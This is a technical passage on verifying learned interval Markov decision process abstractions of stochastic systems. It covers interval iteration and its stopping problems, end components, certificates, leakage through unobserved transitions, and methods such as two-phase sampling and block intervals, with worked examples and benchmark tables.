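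This problem also occurs in chains that weren't built to cause it. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues looked for it in PRISM's own benchmark suite. With a tolerance of one in a million, 67 of 294 results had an error larger than the tolerance, but only two were off by more than 0.001 and none by more than 0.01. However, in separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, they found a probability that value iteration computed as 0.329 and interval iteration as 0.687. Errors of that size seem to be rare, but the solver's output doesn't show when one has occurred.

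### Bounding the value from both sides

Interval iteration runs the same update on two lists of values:

1. Find the states from which success is impossible, and make the further changes to the model described below.
2. Set L to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Set U to 0 at the states from step 1 and 1 elsewhere.
3. Update both lists in every sweep.
4. Stop when U − L is at most ε in every state.

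The guarantee holds because the update is monotone, meaning that raising the values of successors never lowers the updated value. The true values p do not change under the update, so if L ≤ p ≤ U before a sweep, the same holds after it. L and U are therefore valid bounds at every sweep, and at the end both are within ε of p. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of p but may be on the wrong side of it, so a safety claim should be based on L or U.

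The delivery robot from earlier moves from "far" to "near" with probability in [0.7, 0.9] and docks from "near" with probability in [0.4, 0.6]. Its worst-case probability of docking from "far" is about 0.483.

| Sweeps | Lower value of "far" | Upper value of "far" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.574 |
| 8 | 0.468 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.4823 | 0.4833 |

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is solver error, which shrinks with more sweeps. The range between the robot's worst case of 0.48 and best case of 0.84 comes from the transition intervals, so further sweeps don't narrow it. Computing both cases to a known accuracy takes two runs of interval iteration, each with one list of lower bounds and one of upper bounds.

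In the robot example, 16 sweeps narrow the gap between the bounds to 0.001 because the robot soon either docks or falls. For the state that loops back to itself with probability 0.999, the gap after n sweeps is 0.999ⁿ, so the same accuracy takes about 6,900 sweeps. Haddad and Monmege's prototype took 10,548 sweeps on their chain and ended with bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005. *Sound Value Iteration* describes another small example on which PRISM and Storm, another model checker, each took roughly 300,000 iterations.

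Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of sweeps. Suppose that, whatever choices are made, the system has some path of at most I steps to the goal or to failure, and let η be the smallest positive transition probability. Then each block of I steps decides the outcome with probability at least η^I, and after n blocks the gap is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For their chain, where I = 10 and η = 0.5, the limit is about 70,700 sweeps, nearly seven times as many as the prototype used. A solver could compute this limit in advance and run that many sweeps without an upper sequence, but the number grows exponentially with I. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits two groups with independently finding the test that stops the solver as soon as the two sequences are close enough.

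### Why the upper sequence can stall

A robot that has fallen stays where it is, so if the upper value of that state started at 1, it would stay at 1 forever. Step 2 therefore sets such states to 0. More complicated traps are harder to spot. Suppose that the system can move from state A to A or B, with the probability of each in the interval [0, 1], and that B leads to the goal or to failure with probability 0.5 each.

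In the best case, the adversary eventually moves to B, so A's value is 0.5. But the upper update sets U(A) to the larger of U(A) and U(B), which keeps U(A) at 1 even after U(B) drops to 0.5 in the first sweep. In the worst case, the adversary stays in A forever and the true value is 0. The upper update then sets U(A) to the smaller of U(A) and U(B), so U(A) drops to 0.5 and stays there.

| | Lower sequence reaches | True value of A | Upper sequence reaches |
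|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both cases the upper value is a correct bound, but it is useless for deciding when to stop because the gap never falls below 0.5. The gap remains because the equation for A has many solutions. Any number from 0.5 to 1 solves the best-case equation, and any number from 0 to 0.5 solves the worst-case one. The sequence from below converges to the smallest solution, which is the true value, and the sequence from above converges to the largest.

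These traps are called end components. An end component is a set of states, together with choices that keep the system in the set forever and allow it to reach any state in the set from any other.

### Repairing the model

For the worst case of an interval Markov chain, the solver only needs to find every state from which the adversary can avoid the goal forever. It starts with all the states except the goal and repeatedly deletes any state from which the adversary can't keep all the probability inside the remaining set. The adversary can keep it inside exactly when every lower bound out of the set is zero and the upper bounds into the set add up to at least 1. In the example, the solver deletes B first, because B moves to the goal with probability 0.5. A and the failure state remain, so both get the upper value 0. Any end component without the goal would also survive the deletions, so the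 deleted states contain none, and the two sequences converge to the same values.

The best case needs a different fix, because a state in an end component may still reach the target by leaving the component. The standard method is to collapse the component into a single state and keep only the choices that leave it. For A, this removes the option of staying, so the system moves to B and the upper value becomes 0.5.

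With intervals, however, A can leave with arbitrarily small positive probability, and a model that allows this would have the old problem again. Haddad and Monmege avoid this by using the corners of Δ(s, a), where all the probabilities except at most one equal an endpoint of their interval. If d is the common denominator of the interval endpoints, any positive probability at a corner is at least 1/d. They create a separate action for each exit and give that exit a lower bound of 1/d, which does not change the best-case value and takes only polynomial time.

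But it can make convergence very slow. If the move from A to B has the interval [0, 0.3333333], then d is ten million. The upper sequence repeatedly uses the smallest permitted exit probability, and the gap takes about 62 million sweeps to fall to 0.001. A larger valid lower bound would help, but Haddad and Monmege prove that deciding whether the smallest positive probability at a corner equals 1/d is NP-complete. This matters for learned intervals because their endpoints have many digits.

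Deflating avoids the denominator by leaving the model unchanged and lowering the upper values directly. To succeed from inside an end component, the system first has to leave it. Each way of leaving gives an average of U over the states outside, conditional on the system leaving, and the probability of success is at most the highest of these averages. For A, the only way out leads to B, so the solver can lower U(A) to U(B) at once.

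Tasks that never end, such as visiting two rooms repeatedly, need a similar graph analysis before any probabilities are computed. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* first finds the sets of states in which the task is permanently won or lost, then bounds the probability of reaching them.

### When a controller plays against the adversary

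Haddad and Monmege assume that one side chooses both the action and the distribution. This covers interval Markov chains and verification under every policy, but not synthesis, where the controller and the adversary have opposing objectives.

Suppose a robot in room P can try to dock, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or go to room Q. In Q it can try to dock, which succeeds with probability 0.2, or try to return to P, staying in Q if it fails. A failed docking ends the task. If each attempt to return succeeds with probability in [0.01, 1], the robot will eventually get back to P if it keeps trying. Both rooms then have the value 0.9, and collapsing them into one state is correct.

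If the interval is [0, 1] instead, the adversary can keep the robot in Q forever. The value of Q is then 0.2, while the value of P is still 0.9. Collapsing the two rooms would give Q the value 0.9, which is an unsafe overestimate.

Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore collapse end components only if the adversary can't remove any successor of an action. Interval models have this property if they are stable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues, so that a transition's lower bound is zero only if its upper bound is zero too. Without this property, Meggendorfer and colleagues can still make the two reachability bounds converge when the controller maximises the probability of reaching a goal. When the controller minimises a probability, such as that of reaching danger, their method may have to enumerate every possible set of successors, and there can be exponentially many. They conjecture that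 this is avoidable. Abstractions learned by counting often have zeros as lower bounds, so they tend to lack this property.

### Which side a guarantee needs

Most certificates need only one of the two sequences.

| Claim | Sequence needed | If the solver stops early |
|---|---|---|
| The system reaches the goal with probability at least λ | from below | valid, perhaps too low |
| The system reaches danger with probability at most μ | from above | valid, perhaps too high |
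| The model cannot guarantee more than λ′ | from above | valid, perhaps too high |

The flawed stopping rule is harmless for the first claim. In the example with probability 0.999, the solver's answer of 0.0005 is a valid but loose lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. The first claim also needs no preprocessing.

If the goal in that example is a danger instead, the same solver run returns 0.0005 as the probability of reaching it, when the true probability is 0.5. Iteration from below computes the probability of danger within k steps, so the result is exact for a claim about k steps but gives little information about later ones. To support a claim without a deadline, the solver has to start from 1 and work down, with an adversary that makes danger as likely as possible. A stalled upper sequence can't make that claim false, but it can leave μ at 1, so the bound may be useless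 without the repairs.

The third claim matters to an engineer whose λ is lower than hoped. If the upper sequence is far above λ, more sweeps or repairing the model may help. If the two are close, the abstraction is limiting the guarantee, and only better intervals will raise it.

Badings and colleagues use DARSY to certify lower bounds on the probability of success, and iteration from below is enough for these. The tool can also compute upper bounds, but for tasks without a deadline these are valid only if they are computed by iterating from above.

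### Faster ways to close the gap

Topological interval iteration splits the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solves the groups one at a time, starting with those that cannot reach any other group. Baier and colleagues extended it to two-sided bounds. The method saves work if the system passes through distinct phases. It saves little in an abstraction where noise can carry the system from almost any cell to almost any other, because nearly all the states then form one group.

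For each state, sound value iteration tracks the probability r_k of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability q_k of still being undecided after k steps. If u is the highest value of any undecided state, that state satisfies u ≤ r_k + q_k · u, so u is at most the largest ratio r_k/(1 − q_k) among the undecided states. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on the values of these states. In the example with probability 0.999, both bounds equal the exact value, 0.0005/0.001 = 0.5, after one sweep instead of 6,900. Models with many different states benefit less because their ratios differ. If a model includes choices, the bounds must also hold for all of them.

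Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. The solver iterates from below until the changes are small, adds a small amount to every value to form the guess, and applies one update to it. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, because the sequence from below starts beneath it and, by monotonicity, never exceeds it. In the same example, a guess of 0.0015 rises to about 0.0020, so the solver rejects it and continues iterating. A guess of 0.5005 falls slightly, so the solver accepts it. Meggendorfer and colleagues found this method more efficient in practice than fixing upper bounds in advance, and their software uses it for robust models.

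Policy iteration and linear programming do not have the stopping problem. According to *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, most entrants in tool competitions still rely on value iteration, although both its variants and policy iteration generally need exponential time in the worst case. Bahmani and colleagues implemented both value iteration and strategy improvement for stable interval models. Their value iteration is slightly imprecise because of the way it makes the upper bounds converge. Their strategy improvement improves the adversary's choices step by step, solving a small linear programme each time. It is exact and takes only slightly more computation.

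### Rounding errors

The argument that L stays below the true value assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds each result to about 16 digits, and rounding to the nearest number can push L slightly above the true value. To prevent this, the solver can use directed rounding, which modern processors support, to round every operation down when it computes L and up when it computes U. Both bounds then remain valid, but the gap between them may stop shrinking before it reaches ε, so the solver also needs a limit on the number of sweeps.

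In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) verified interval iteration with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics of Markov decision processes down to low-level code. The proof guarantees that the returned bounds enclose the true value, but not that the rounded sequences converge. They built the code into the model checker mcsta, where it ran at a speed competitive with unverified tools.

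Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 standard benchmark models. They also found that mcsta's earlier, hand-written interval iteration for expected rewards diverged on some inputs.

Their proof covers models with exact transition probabilities. With intervals, the solver also has to round safely inside greedy allocation. For instance, if the computed worst distribution adds up to slightly more than 1, the average may be slightly too high. The inequality for checking a worst case without sorting avoids this problem, because it gives a valid lower bound for any number t. The solver can take t from greedy allocation and evaluate the inequality's right-hand side with directed rounding, and the bound holds even if t is slightly off. The learned intervals also need to be rounded outward, since their endpoints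 are numerical approximations of beta quantiles.

For most learned abstractions, rounding is a much smaller risk than stopping early. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in each update changes the final value by at most about 10⁻¹⁶ times the expected number of steps until the outcome is decided. In the example with probability 0.999, the expected number is 1,000 steps, so the total rounding error is around 10⁻¹³, while stopping after the first sweep gives an error of 0.4995.

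### Certificates that others can check

A user who doesn't trust the solver can check its result. For an upper bound on the probability of reaching a dangerous state, the certificate is the list U, with the value 1 at the dangerous states. The checker applies one update to U, in exact fractions if necessary, and accepts U if no value increases. This is the test from optimistic value iteration, and it requires no preprocessing or knowledge of how the solver found U.

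For a list L of lower bounds, the certificate has to show both that no value falls under the update and that the adversary can't put off the outcome for ever. Without the second condition, L(A) = 0.5 would pass in the worst case of the example with A and B, although the true value is 0. One way to show that the second condition holds is to give each state a whole number, its rank, with rank 0 for the goal and for all the states where L is 0. Every distribution allowed in any other state must then give a positive probability to states of lower rank. This is quick to check with intervals, because it holds exactly when some lower bound into the lower-ranked states is positive or the upper bounds into all the other states add up to less than 1. State A fails this check, since the adversary can keep the system there with probability 1. For a synthesised controller, the certificate also lists the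 chosen action in each state.

### What the tools do with interval models

Baier and colleagues added interval iteration to PRISM for ordinary Markov decision processes, and Storm also offers it for these models. Support for interval models has lagged. In December 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues reported that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl still stopped iterating on interval models without guaranteeing a bound on the error, and that PRISM accepted only models in which the adversary can't remove successors.

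Their prototype computes both bounds to an accuracy of one in a million. They compared it with PRISM on four standard models to which they had added intervals.

| Model | States | Prototype with guaranteed error (seconds) | PRISM without (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

On these models PRISM's answers matched the guaranteed ones, and computing the guaranteed answers never took much more than twice as long. IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading each of the four models, probably because it needs an explicit list of all transitions. An abstraction learned from data already comes in that form.

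## Unobserved transitions and properties without a time limit

No finite number of samples can show that a transition is impossible, so the adversary can use transitions that nobody has observed. If the property has no time limit, the adversary can do this over an unlimited number of steps. Interval iteration can therefore compute the model's worst-case probability to any accuracy and still return zero for a system that never fails.

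### The bound for an unobserved transition

Suppose that M samples start in a cell and none of their inflated successors touches some other cell. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound p on that transition then solves (1 − p)^M = β′/2, where β′ is the error probability allowed for the interval. This gives

p = 1 − (β′/2)^(1/M) ≈ ln(2/β′) / M.

If a total error of 0.001 is split over a million intervals, β′ is 10⁻⁹ and ln(2/β′) is about 21.4.

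| Samples per cell | Upper bound for one unobserved transition | Unobserved cells that could absorb all the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 0.00214 | 468 |
| 100,000 | 0.000214 | 4,670 |

The last column matters when the lower bounds are zero, as they often are in learned abstractions. The adversary can then assign a total probability of 1 to 48 cells that the system never entered in 1,000 samples.

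A better confidence interval would not solve the problem, because a system with a rare transition and a system without it can produce the same data. If the transition has probability 0.00214, for example, 10,000 samples all miss it with probability 5 · 10⁻¹⁰. But a cruder interval makes the problem much worse. Hoeffding's upper bound on the probability of an unobserved transition shrinks only like 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples the bound is 0.10, so ten unobserved successor cells can together receive all of the probability.

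### Leakage over time

Consider a system that stayed in its safe region in every sample, and a model with a single unsafe state. With 10,000 samples per cell, the adversary can enter the unsafe state with probability 0.00214 at each step. The certified probability of staying safe for h steps is then at most

(1 − p)^h = (β′/2)^(h/M).

This is about 0.81 after 100 steps and 0.12 after 1,000, and it tends to zero as h grows. More data slows the decline but cannot stop it. Certifying a probability λ over h steps takes at least

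M = h · ln(2/β′) / ln(1/λ)

samples per cell, or about 2.1 million for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps. For 400 cells and one input, that makes 850 million samples, and a controller that acts ten times a second gets through 1,000 steps in under two minutes. The leak is larger still if the unsafe region consists of several cells with separate intervals. With ten unobserved unsafe cells, the certified probability can drop to 0.12 after only 100 steps.

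These figures are pessimistic because the adversary can choose the worst case in every cell at once. If all 400 cells had a leak of 0.00214, the four million samples would contain about 8,600 unsafe successors, but they contain none. The intervals don't reflect this combined evidence because the union bound treats each one separately.

The noise determines whether the limit of zero is correct. Take the rule x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), with the safe region [−5, 5]. If w is normal with standard deviation 0.5, the chance of leaving in one step from any safe state is below one in three million but at least 10⁻²³. The system therefore eventually leaves with probability 1, and zero is the correct probability of staying safe with no time limit. If instead w never exceeds 1 in size, the next state is never more than 3.5 from zero. The system then stays safe forever, but a model learned by counting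 alone still gives zero, as it does in the first case.

### The product with an automaton

Other properties without a deadline may suffer in the same way. To determine which ones do, we can express them all as automata. An automaton has finitely many memory states and updates its memory according to the labels of the cells the system visits. For the errand of collecting a parcel and taking it to the depot without crossing the road, four memory states are enough: "no parcel", "carrying", "delivered" and "failed".

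A deterministic parity automaton also assigns a whole number to each memory state. An infinite run satisfies the property if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even, though some papers use the largest. In the errand, "delivered" has the number 0 and the other memory states have 1. The memory never leaves "delivered", so 0 occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot makes its delivery.

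The product of the model and the automaton has one state for each pair of a cell and a memory state, so 400 cells and four memory states make 1,600 pairs. The transition intervals depend only on the cells, and the labels determine how the memory state changes. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, for every controller and every adversary, the probability of an accepted run in the product equals the probability that the original model satisfies the property. A solver can therefore work on the product. For a task that ends, like the errand, it computes the probability of reaching a pair whose memory state is "delivered".

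The automaton's determinism matters. Many tools use smaller automata that guess, for instance, the moment from which the robot will stay in its goal. Bahmani and colleagues show that automata suited to ordinary Markov decision processes remain suitable for stable models, in which the adversary can't remove a transition. In an unstable model, the adversary can react to the guess, so in general only automata whose guesses can be settled from the past alone are safe.

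### Which properties have a forced value of zero

In an appendix to their paper on factored abstractions, Nazeri and colleagues identify the properties that get the value zero merely because every upper bound is positive. They assume that, for every state, action and possible successor, some allowed distribution gives that successor a positive probability.

In an interval model, any average of allowed distributions is also allowed. The adversary can therefore average them into one distribution that gives every cell at least some probability ε > 0, and use it at every step. (In a factored model, it averages within each coordinate and multiplies the results.) Every finite sequence of cells then occurs infinitely often, whatever the controller does. The automaton's memory eventually enters a group of memory states that it cannot leave, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often.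 The smallest number assigned to a state in the group determines whether the run satisfies the property.

The check needs only the automaton and the labels of the cells:

1. Draw an arrow from one memory state to another if the label of at least one cell causes that change.
2. Find the bottom components, which are groups of memory states that can all reach one another and have no arrow leading out.
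3. Call a bottom component accepting if its smallest number is even.
4. Search backwards from the accepting components.

If the search does not reach the initial memory state, the property's worst-case value is zero regardless of the controller or the amount of data. Nazeri and colleagues call such a property "small". Once the labels are gathered, the check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. It does not use the transition intervals, so a user can run it before collecting any data.

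The table applies the check to some common properties, in a model with goal cells, unsafe cells and cells that are neither.

| Property | Bottom components | Forced to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the unsafe set | "violated", rejecting | yes |
| Eventually reach the goal | "reached", accepting | no |
| Reach the goal without first entering the unsafe set | "reached", accepting; "violated", rejecting | no |
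| Return to the goal again and again | one component, accepting | no |
| Eventually enter the goal and stay there for ever | one component, rejecting | yes |
| Return to the goal again and again, and never enter the unsafe set | "violated", rejecting | yes |

The classification is exact, because positive upper bounds alone do not force the value to zero when the memory can reach an accepting bottom component. One example keeps the cells, actions and labels but gives every transition probability exactly 1/N, where N is the number of states. This model satisfies the assumption about upper bounds and leaves the adversary no choice. A path of ℓ steps into the accepting component has probability at least 1/N^ℓ, so every controller succeeds with positive probability. A particular learned model may still have value zero for other reasons.

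A forced zero also makes synthesis pointless, because all controllers tie and the solver returns an arbitrary one.

The assumption fails for a sink state that the model can never leave, such as the one in the August 2025 method of Nazeri and colleagues. If the sink counts as failure and the adversary can move some probability into it from every cell, then the property of returning to the goal repeatedly also has value zero. That method formally covers infinite horizons, but in this case it can give informative lower bounds only for properties that a run can satisfy in finite time.

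### When reaching a goal keeps a positive bound

A reach-avoid task ends when the system reaches the goal, so leakage matters only until then. Suppose that from every cell outside the goal, the system enters the goal at the next step with probability at least g and the unsafe set with probability at most p, and otherwise tries again. The worst-case probability of success solves v = g + (1 − g − p) · v, so

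v = g / (g + p).

With p = 0.00214, v is 0.98 for g = 0.1, 0.82 for g = 0.01 and 0.32 for g = 0.001. If g is zero, v is zero. So v is high only if the guaranteed progress towards the goal is fast compared with the leak.

Zero lower bounds on single transitions do not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the system always lands in one of two neighbouring cells, each with the interval [0, 1], and there are ten unobserved cells with an upper bound of 0.021 each. The adversary can put at most 0.21 on the unobserved cells, so at least 0.79 goes to the two neighbours. If both are close to the goal, the system makes progress. With 48 unobserved cells, the adversary can avoid both neighbours, so progress is no longer guaranteed.

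*Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) describes how nonzero upper bounds on unobserved transitions ruin value iteration. In the first sweeps from below, nearly all cells still have the value 0. If these cells can together absorb all the probability, a cell whose lower bounds towards the goal are zero also keeps the value 0. The iteration then stops with no guarantee over a large part of the state space. Refining the partition eventually causes this failure, because it adds cells while the upper bound for each unobserved cell hardly changes. In the paper's unicycle experiment, a plain interval model gave poor guarantees with a million noise samples and almost identical results with ten million. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound of 0.0033 for a million samples and β′ = 10⁻⁹,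 so 306 cells are enough to absorb all the probability. The corresponding Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.00002.

Zero lower bounds also complicate tasks that never end. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a solver can find the states from which the controller succeeds with probability 1, then maximise the chance of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues give an unstable model where this method fails. The controller can guarantee only a 1/3 probability of reaching such a state, but it can complete the task with probability 2/3 by repeating one action. The adversary can respond by returning the system to the same state, but if it does so for ever, the controller wins.

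### Two-phase sampling

The tool DARSY replaces the many small leaks with a single one. For each cell and input, it draws two independent batches of samples. It inflates the successors in the first, smaller batch and encloses them in a box. The cells that this box touches become the candidate successors. DARSY then uses the second batch to compute an interval for the probability of landing in each candidate, and one more for the probability of landing outside all of them, which the model sends to the sink.

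When none of the 10,000 samples in the second batch lands outside the candidates, the adversary can divert a probability of only 0.00214 in total, instead of 0.00214 for each unobserved cell. The change is sound because the sink counts as failure, so sending a transition there can lower the probability of success but never raise it. It also makes the model much smaller. For the pendulum abstraction, DARSY stores about five million transitions instead of about 4.8 billion. Because β is split among fewer intervals, each interval can also be slightly narrower.

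The batches must be independent because a box drawn around a set of samples always contains those samples. Suppose the state is a single number, and someone draws an uninflated box around 10,000 successors, then uses the same successors to bound the probability of landing outside it. None of them ever fall outside the box, so the bound is always 0.00214. The true probability of landing outside exceeds this bound about 22 times as often as the stated error allows.

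The sink does not help with safety properties that have no time limit, because the adversary can still leak probability into it from every cell. Badings and colleagues therefore restrict DARSY to properties that a finite run can satisfy, and its safety properties have a fixed number of steps, 15 in their example. With 15 steps, the leakage formula gives 0.768 for the two-dimensional temperature benchmark with 1,000 samples. This equals the certified value, so leakage seems to explain the entire loss there.

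### Limits on the noise

Some outside knowledge can rule out transitions permanently. Nazeri and colleagues suggest using a conservative bound on the range of the noise, while still learning the dynamics and the noise distribution from data. For the rule x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k), suppose |w(k)| ≤ 1. Two successors of the same state then differ by at most 2, so each observed successor limits where the others can be, after the usual inflation for cell width. The probability of moving to any cell outside these limits has an upper bound of exactly zero. In the example with the safe region [−5, 5], enough samples and small enough cells would then certify that the system stays safe forever with probability 1.

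This guarantee holds only if the bound on the noise is correct. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, and truncating it at a large value would produce a false certificate when the true value is zero.

For systems with known dynamics, Gracia and colleagues estimate the range instead. They take a ball of noise values that, with high confidence, contains all but a small fraction of the noise's probability. If the ball is just large enough to contain a million noise samples, this fraction, the leak, is at most 0.00002, even with an error probability of 10⁻⁹. The noise has the same distribution in every cell, so one bound covers the whole model. If no noise value in the ball leads out of the safe region, the leak alone would allow a certificate of 0.98 over 1,000 steps. Counting each cell separately would take about a million samples per cell for the same result. But the leak remains positive,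 so the certificate without a time limit is still zero.

Finite data cannot justify deleting unobserved transitions without a further assumption. Bahmani and colleagues remark that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model, but this is true only if the model omits every unobserved transition. A known minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities would be enough to justify the omission. If the minimum were 0.01, the chance of missing a possible transition in 10,000 samples would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. A finite chain may have such a minimum, but in a continuous system with normal noise, transitions to distant cells have tiny positive probabilities, so no useful minimum exists.

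If no bound on the noise is available, the user can set a deadline. Nazeri and colleagues note that bounded-horizon versions of small properties generally have non-trivial values. For example, "enter the goal and stay there for ever" can become "enter the goal and stay there for 100 steps", which a finite run can satisfy. However, the number of samples per cell must grow in proportion to the number of steps to keep the leak's effect on the result from growing.

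## Tighter and smaller abstractions

Two-phase sampling limits the leakage to unobserved cells, but the intervals for the remaining transitions may still be too wide to be useful. Smaller cells might narrow them, but halving the width of every cell in an n-dimensional grid multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ and the number of pairs of cells by 4ⁿ. Keeping the same number of samples in each cell also takes 2ⁿ times as much data. In four dimensions, there are 16 times as many cells and 256 times as many pairs, and 16 times as much data is needed. Smaller cells may not even help, because Lipschitz inflation can leave a learned interval just as wide, relative to the probability it bounds, when all the cells shrink together. Several methods therefore tighten or shrink the model in other ways.

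### Subdividing only the starting cells

In their August 2025 method, Nazeri and colleagues divide the starting cells into pieces called voxels but leave the target cells whole, so the finished model has as many states as before. Dividing each of 144 cells into nine voxels takes nine times as many interval computations, whereas a grid of 1,296 smaller cells would have 81 times as many pairs of starting and target cells.

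The test case is a car-parking problem in which a car must weave between two walls to reach its goal. The controller sets the speed and steering angle, and noise disturbs both, as well as the position. Each abstract action aims at one target cell, and is available in a starting cell only if at least 5% of the recorded transitions from there ended in the target. The method picks the best input for each voxel separately, so the input can partly compensate for the car's position in the cell. Building the model from 200 million recorded transitions took about 72 minutes and produced 827 actions. The model checker PRISM then found the best strategy in less than a second.

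The car's dynamics suggest why the guarantee was useless without voxels. The car's next position is its current position plus a movement that does not depend on that position, so L_X is 1. If the method inflates each successor to a square box, the box is between one and two cells wide, depending on where in the cell the sample started, so it never fits inside a target cell. With four voxels per cell, the boxes are between half a cell and one cell wide. With nine, they are between a third and two thirds of a cell wide, which is small enough for many of them to fit.

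### Splitting the cells that matter for the task

A uniform grid has small cells even where the outcome is already clear. Dutreix and Coogan avoid this for systems with known dynamics in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*. They start with a coarse partition and compute the worst-case and best-case probabilities of satisfying the requirement for each cell. Some cells remain undecided because the required probability lies between the two.

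The algorithm follows the likely paths through the model from each undecided cell. It gives points to the cells on these paths according to how much the undecided range might narrow if the uncertainty about them disappeared. It then splits the highest-scoring cells in half along their longest side, and repeats the process until the undecided cells take up a small enough share of the region.

Dutreix and Coogan tested the method on a two-variable model of a bistable switch, with two requirements. The first run took 12 rounds and just under two hours, and ended with 3,531 cells. The second took 13 rounds and three and a quarter hours, and ended with 4,845. The dynamics were the same in both runs, but the small cells ended up in different places. The method did better than their earlier one, which split every undecided cell in every round.

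However, a split can make the bounds worse. In the running example, x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), the learned interval for the probability of moving from [0, 1) to [−1, 0) approaches [0.136, 0.499] as the number of samples grows. Suppose the algorithm splits the target in half and leaves the starting cell whole. Each inflated successor is an interval of length 0.5, the same length as each half, so it almost never fits inside a half and often touches both. The new intervals are [0, 0.157] for the half farther from the starting cell and [0, 0.477] for the nearer half. Together they allow any total from 0 to 0.635, a wider range than before the split. Dutreix and Coogan note that upper bounds can add up in this way, though they expect the undecided volume to vanish in the limit for continuous dynamics.

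A further complication for learned models is that the confidence level assumes a partition chosen independently of the samples, but the algorithm chooses the partition using intervals computed from those samples. One solution is to refine with one dataset and compute the final intervals from a fresh one, much as two-phase sampling does for candidate successors. DARSY only adds grid lines along the edges of the goal and unsafe regions, and does not refine cells according to the task. In November 2026, Nazeri and colleagues listed adaptive partitioning as a direction for future work.

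### Bounds on blocks of cells

When a split loosens the bounds, the old interval for the undivided target is still correct, so the model can keep it as an extra constraint. A two-layer model does this systematically by grouping the cells into non-overlapping blocks and bounding the probability of landing in each block as well as in each cell.

Gracia and Lahijanian, who credit the idea to earlier work, illustrate it with six cells in a row and noise divided into five equally likely pieces. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. No piece is certain to lead to a particular cell, so every lower bound is zero. The upper bounds are 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others. An adversary limited only by these intervals can avoid cells 5 and 6 altogether, although the fifth piece always leads to one of them. Grouping cells 5 and 6 into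 a block, which has a lower bound of 0.2, rules this out.

Suppose the six cells have the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the blocks are cells 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The block intervals are then [0.2, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. Greedy allocation needs only a small extension to find the worst distribution:

1. Give every cell its lower bound, which is zero here.
2. Bring each block up to its own lower bound, starting with the block's lowest-valued cells. Cells 1, 3 and 5 get 0.2 each.
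3. Hand out the rest in order of value, without exceeding the upper bound of any cell or block. Cell 2 gets 0.2, which fills the first block, and cell 3 gets the last 0.2.

| Model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for cells only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Intervals for cells and blocks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
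| Fixed probability for each set | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last row shows a set-valued model, in which each piece of noise keeps its probability of 0.2 and the adversary chooses only which of two possible cells that piece leads to.

DARSY learns the block intervals by counting transitions into whole blocks. Badings and colleagues give two reasons why these intervals can be much tighter. An inflated successor that straddles two cells of the same block counts as inside the block, so it raises the block's lower bound. A block of rarely reached cells also has one small upper bound, as the sink does in two-phase sampling, instead of the sum of many.

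The table compares some of the guarantees from 100,000 samples per cell and input.

| Benchmark | Guarantee, cells only | Guarantee, with blocks | Solving time, cells only (seconds) | Solving time, with blocks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one dimension, reach-avoid | 0.000 | 0.738 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Temperature, one dimension, safety | 0.548 | 0.800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 0.622 | 0.743 | 166 | 251 |
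| Pendulum, triangular noise | 0.992 | 0.992 | 9 | 44 |
| Mountain car | 0.974 | 0.974 | 202 | 1,159 |
| Temperature, four dimensions, safety | 0.995 | 0.995 | 71 | 496 |

In the ten benchmarks other than the first three, the results were the same to three decimal places with or without blocks. Blocks can also slightly weaken the guarantee, because their intervals use up part of the permitted error β. With 1,000 samples, they lowered the guarantee for the two-dimensional temperature benchmark from 0.768 to 0.767.

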